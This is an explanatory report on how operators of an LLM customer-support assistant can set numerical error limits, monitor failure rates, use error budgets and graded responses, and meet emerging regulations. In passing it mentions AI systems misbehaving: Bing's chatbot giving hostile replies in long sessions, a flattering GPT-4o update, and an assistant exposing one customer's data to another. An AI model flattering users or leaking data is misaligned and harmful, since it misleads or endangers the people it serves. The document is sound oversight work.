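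Severity depends on how wrong the output is, how the system is used, and whether anyone can undo the harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed judging medical devices that use generative AI by how independently they act and how consequential an incorrect output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, takes a similar approach in a framework for its examiners. It notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

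| Failure | Severity | Limit | Owner | Response if the limit is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy or irrelevant reply | Minor: the customer asks again | 0.5% of requests over four weeks | Support manager | Stop other changes until the rate recovers |
| Refund wrongly granted | Moderate: the shop loses money | One per 1,000 refund requests | Finance director | Require staff approval for smaller refunds |
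| Advice that costs a customer over $100 | Serious: staff can repair it, but slowly | One per 100,000 requests, and ten a week | Head of customer service | Review every case and restrict the topic |
| One customer's data shown to another | Severe: nobody can undo it | No permitted number | Data protection officer | Close the tool involved at once |

For the last row, the shop commits to acting on every case instead of setting a limit of zero. No amount of testing can show that a failure rate is exactly zero, and NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste resources. The shop also requires particular controls, such as software that lets the assistant retrieve only the logged-in customer's records.

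Each owner needs the authority to order the response, and someone else should check the owner's figures. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this checking "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. The guidance excludes generative AI, but the principle applies equally well to a support assistant. For example, if the support manager's bonus depends on how many conversations the assistant handles without staff, somebody else should decide what counts as a clumsy reply.

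### A rate limit and a count limit

The third row of the table has a rate limit to control the risk each customer takes when sending a request, and a count limit to control the total harm. Here the count limit also reflects how much harm the shop can repair. If each serious error takes staff four hours to fix, ten a week will fill one full-time job.

| Requests per week | Errors allowed by the rate limit | Errors allowed by the count limit | Highest average rate that meets both |
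|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 10 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 million | 50 | 10 | 1 in 500,000 |

At 200,000 requests a week, the rate limit of one serious error per 100,000 requests is stricter than the count limit of ten a week, because it allows only two errors. At 5 million requests a week, the count limit is stricter. An assistant that still fails once in 100,000 requests now makes 50 serious errors a week, five times the count limit, although its failure rate hasn't changed. In general, with a rate limit *r*, a weekly count limit *C* and *n* requests a week, the failure rate must not exceed the smaller of *r* and *C*/*n*.

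The shop could hire four more people to repair 50 errors a week and raise its limit on the error count to match. That would be reasonable for errors that staff can fully repair, but customers who never notice the bad advice won't ask for one. For very large services, limiting only the error rate permits a great deal of harm. At the 2.6 billion messages a day that ChatGPT received in mid-2025, one serious error per 100,000 messages would mean 26,000 serious errors a day.

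The shop also has to say whether "ten a week" is an average or a ceiling for every week. If errors are independent and average ten a week, more than ten will occur in about 42% of weeks. To keep the chance of exceeding ten in any given week to 5%, the average can be no higher than about 6.2. At 5 million requests a week, that means a failure rate of about one in 810,000 instead of one in 500,000.

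### Comparing the upper end of the estimate with the limit

An estimated failure rate comes with a range, and operators should compare the upper end of that range with the limit. Suppose the shop grades 200,000 requests and finds one serious error. The point estimate is 0.5 per 100,000, half the limit, but the upper end of the range at 95% confidence is 2.4 per 100,000.

Relying on the point estimate would also reward operators for testing less. An operator that grades only 1,000 requests will almost certainly find no serious errors, even if its system fails at ten times the permitted rate. Its point estimate would then be zero, but the upper end would be about 300 per 100,000. The table shows how many requests the shop must grade before the upper end falls to one in 100,000, assuming the grader makes no mistakes.

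| Serious errors found | Requests graded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

However, a good system will often fail the check. If its true error rate is half the limit, a sample of 300,000 requests has only a 22% chance of containing no errors and therefore passing. With 2 million requests, the chance of passing is 79%.

Failing the check therefore shouldn't always have the same consequence. If the upper end is below the limit, the system is within tolerance. If the lower end is above the limit, the system has almost certainly broken it. If the limit falls between the two ends, the data are inconclusive, and the owner's response should depend on the severity of the error. The shop can carry on while it grades more conversations if the errors are only clumsy replies, but for serious errors it should add a precaution, such as sending warranty questions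 to staff, until it has enough data.

A shop with 1,000 requests a day would need 300 days to collect the smallest sample in the table, so it can't enforce a limit of one failure in 100,000 requests by measurement. It should instead reduce the damage a single failure can do, for example by letting the assistant quote the warranty terms but not decide whether a claim is valid.

The same caution applies to counts. If the shop learns of only half its serious errors, five known errors in a week mean that about ten occurred.

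### Error budgets

Software engineers manage frequent minor failures with an error budget, the number of failures a service may have in a given period. The budget follows from a service-level objective, the share of requests that should succeed. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a policy for an example game service at Google. If the objective is 99.9% and the service receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them can fail. If more fail, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service meets its objective again.

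The budget is meant to settle the ongoing conflict between releasing new features and keeping the service stable. While budget remains, the team can release. According to Thurgood's policy, changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so it is sensible to stop them when the budget runs out. The policy also requires an investigation whenever a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, even if the service is still within its objective.

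Applied to the shop's limit on clumsy replies, 0.5% of 800,000 requests over four weeks gives a budget of 4,000. The speed at which the operator is using it is called the burn rate:

burn rate = share of budget used / share of period elapsed

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts four weeks. If the assistant gives 1,600 clumsy replies in the first week, it has used 40% of the budget in 25% of the time, which is a burn rate of 1.6. At that rate, the budget will run out after two and a half weeks.

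A team shouldn't wait until then to act. Google Cloud (2018) recommends a rolling period, such as the last 30 days, because with calendar months a bad failure on 30 June would stop counting on 1 July. In another post, Google Cloud describes a policy with three thresholds. Automated alerts first notify the reliability engineers, who then call in the developers if they need help. If the 30-day budget runs out before anyone has found the cause, the engineers block releases.

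Error budgets are harder to use for LLM systems, partly because a clumsy reply looks like any other until somebody grades it, whereas a web server can usually count its own errors. If the shop grades 5,000 requests a week and finds 40 clumsy replies, the true total for 200,000 requests could be between about 1,100 and 2,100, which would mean a burn rate from 1.1 to 2.1.

Stopping changes may also not help. If customers have started asking harder questions, or the provider has altered a rented model, the failure rate will stay high however long the shop waits. The fix may itself be a change, such as a new system prompt, so the policy has to allow fixes that have passed their tests. Google Cloud also warns that when developers keep working during a freeze, unreleased changes build up and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows.

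An error budget is the wrong tool for rare, severe failures. Under a budget, failures are interchangeable and the team is free to use up its allowance, but a month without a leaked address doesn't entitle the shop to leak one later. The numbers are also too small to guide decisions. One serious error per 100,000 requests gives the shop a four-week budget of eight, so two errors would use a quarter of it, and chance alone could easily produce two. The budget also grows with traffic. At 5 million requests a week, the same limit would allow 200 serious errors every four weeks.

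### Graded responses

If staff can respond to a problem only by switching the assistant off, they will hesitate to do it. The shop therefore also needs smaller responses, each with its own trigger.

| Response | Trigger | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The upper end of the estimate passes the limit, or the burn rate stays above 1 | Staff read the failed conversations and grade a fresh sample |
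| Tighter guardrails | The review finds a pattern that a guardrail can catch | Refunds above $20 need approval, down from $50 |
| Narrower access | Failures cluster in one topic, language or tool | Warranty questions go to staff, while order tracking stays open |
| Rollback | The failures began with a recent update | The previous version returns |
| Shutdown | Severe harm is occurring or imminent, and nobody can isolate the cause | Every message goes to staff |

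The shop doesn't have to work through the responses in order. If an address leaks, the shop should disable the tool involved within minutes, before any review. Rollback won't help if nothing has changed recently, and tighter guardrails may block too many good requests to be worth keeping.

NIST recommends stopping deployment "in a safe manner" when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present. That becomes harder as a system grows. If a shop's LLM assistant handles 200,000 requests a week and staff need six minutes for each, replacing it would take 20,000 hours a week, or 500 full-time employees. A shop with only 30 can't shut the assistant down completely without leaving customers without help. It needs a reduced service ready in advance, such as a page that shows delivery status without a language model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC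 Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC suggests documenting and testing such arrangements, including suspension and recovery, for a bank's more consequential or autonomous uses.

In February 2023, Microsoft narrowed access to its Bing search chatbot ten days after launch, limiting users to 5 turns per session and 50 a day. The chatbot had sometimes given hostile or bizarre replies in long conversations, and Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could bring this on. It also said that most people found their answer within five turns, so the limit prevented the long sessions in which the chatbot failed, with little loss to most users. Four days later, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 and 60. It didn't publish failure rates from before and after, so outsiders can't tell how well the limit worked or whether a higher one would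 have been enough.

The shop's plan should name someone who can order a response at the weekend, since OpenAI made its first correction to the flattering GPT-4o update late on a Sunday night. The plan should also specify the evidence needed to reopen the assistant. Otherwise, a temporary restriction may last for years or end as soon as complaints stop.

It is unclear how many operators have written limits and responses like these. Rao and colleagues recorded a lack of trusted standards in 2025, so numerical limits were probably uncommon at the time.

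### When growth needs fresh approval

Whoever approved the assistant at 200,000 requests a week accepted about two serious errors a week at most. At 5 million requests, the same failure rate produces a risk that nobody has approved. The shop can calculate in advance when this will happen. If *C* is the count limit and *r*ᵤ is the upper end of the estimated failure rate, the count limit is at risk once weekly requests reach

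*n* = *C* / *r*ᵤ

With a limit of ten and an upper estimate of one in 200,000, the threshold is 2 million requests a week. If traffic grows by 10% a week from 200,000, it will reach that threshold in about 24 weeks. A review at 1 million requests would come in week 17, leaving seven weeks to improve the assistant, hire more staff or slow traffic growth. If ten is a ceiling for every week rather than an average, the shop should use 6.2 instead, which lowers the threshold to about 1.2 million.

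Bank regulators apply a similar idea to ordinary statistical models. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank need do little more than list and monitor an unimportant model, but it should watch for conditions that would make the model important. One measure of importance is the size of the portfolio the model affects. The guidance also recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. In the OCC's framework, according to Morrison Foerster, operating volume is one factor that may determine how closely people oversee a system.

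A new language, a new tool or a new group of users should also trigger a review, even at low volume, because the old failure rate may not apply. But requiring approval for every small change would slow down fixes. The FDA lets makers of medical devices agree certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a planned change needs no new submission if it is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The shop could similarly let the support manager reword the assistant's greetings freely but require the finance director's approval for any change that affects refunds.

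### Legal duties to monitor

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed general duty. Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. They must follow a written plan and use the data to check that each system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, but the article sets no numerical limits. A shop's support assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

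The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems was available, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

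The law has also become less prescriptive about the monitoring plan. An earlier version, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template, three months before the first providers need it.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Gaining users does not change a system's design, so a private company's system could apparently grow a hundredfold after the deadline without coming under the rules. This gives operators a good reason to set their own thresholds for growth.

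**US banks.** In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new version is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, sets no enforceable standards and leaves out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that these tools still fall under the general expectations for banks' risk management. The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026), titled after the US government's new term for AI, introduced a framework for examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. Under this framework, banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI, because AI mostly adds to risks they already manage, such as credit and compliance. The framework, which is also non-binding, suggests that banks monitor for rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance.

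**Medical devices.** The FDA (2026) took comments until 19 October on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. The paper describes several kinds of monitoring, including repeated tests against preset thresholds, clinicians' review of samples from real use, and checks for declining performance (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). It also considers what should happen when the developer of the underlying model changes it without the device maker's involvement. The law firm Covington (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy. Broader draft guidance asks makers of AI devices to have a monitoring plan, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, but the FDA was still working through comments on it in April 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the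 agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

Rao and colleagues cite M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House budget office, as requiring US federal agencies to monitor their AI systems continuously.

### Objections to numerical limits

Stating a limit lets people question how many errors the shop tolerates. Critics can fairly ask why the limit is ten serious errors a week and not eight or twelve, since no calculation will produce exactly ten. An operator that runs an assistant without a limit also tolerates some number of errors, but nobody can question that number because it hasn't been stated.

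The shop can also justify its limit, starting from what its staff can repair or how often human employees make the same mistake. NIST considers such a human baseline necessary when AI takes over people's work, but difficult to establish because AI systems do the work differently. The shop can also consider how many good requests a stricter limit would block. If a new guardrail would prevent eight serious errors a week but block 2,000 good requests, rejecting it means treating one serious error as less bad than 250 blocked requests. The shop can ask whether it agrees with that trade-off and whether its other limits imply a similar one. For some harms, even an approximate figure would be a guess. NIST accepts that where organisations can't yet specify a tolerance, a risk management framework may not be ready to use. In those cases, restricting what the system can do is more honest than inventing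 a number.

NIST warns that people can game measurements or oversimplify them. For example, adding easy requests can lower an error rate without preventing any errors. Suppose the assistant makes four serious errors in 200,000 requests, twice the permitted rate. If the shop routes another 200,000 simple delivery questions through it and the assistant makes no more serious errors, the rate falls to one in 100,000 and meets the limit. The extra questions don't affect the count limit or a rate calculated only for requests where a serious error is possible.

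Staff can also look less hard for errors, or reclassify serious ones as moderate. Using the upper end of the estimate removes the advantage of looking less. Reclassification is harder to prevent, because some corrections are legitimate. Under Thurgood's policy, for example, a team can carry on with new features if the errors that used up the budget were miscategorised and affected no users, and disputes go to the chief technology officer. The shop could have someone outside the support team approve each reclassification, and publish the number of reclassifications internally. Staff could still game the limits, but an operator without limits can explain away bad results even more easily.

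**Risks to people who never accepted them.** The definitions of tolerance concern the risk an organisation is ready to bear, but a customer whose address leaks to a violent former partner bears far more of the harm than the shop. NIST acknowledges that the remaining risk falls directly on users and other affected people, some of whom never use the system. Better statistics can't answer this objection, which is the most serious of the three.

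An operator can change how the risk is shared. When it sets limits, it can count customers' losses in full, not only its own costs from refunds and lawsuits. It can publish the limits, compensate people without making them sue, and let them choose a human instead. It should also check the limits for each group separately. With 5 million requests a week, ten serious errors are within both of the shop's limits. But if 2% of the requests are in Urdu and all ten errors occur there, the rate for Urdu speakers is ten per 100,000, ten times the limit.

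These measures leave the decision with the organisation. Where the harm is severe and falls on outsiders, there is a good case for setting the limit in law instead. The EU has done this for one kind of failure. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited providers from offering systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report. The rule doesn't set a permitted rate for generating such images, so regulators and courts will have to judge which safeguards are adequate. A provider can't avoid the rule by declaring a higher risk tolerance.
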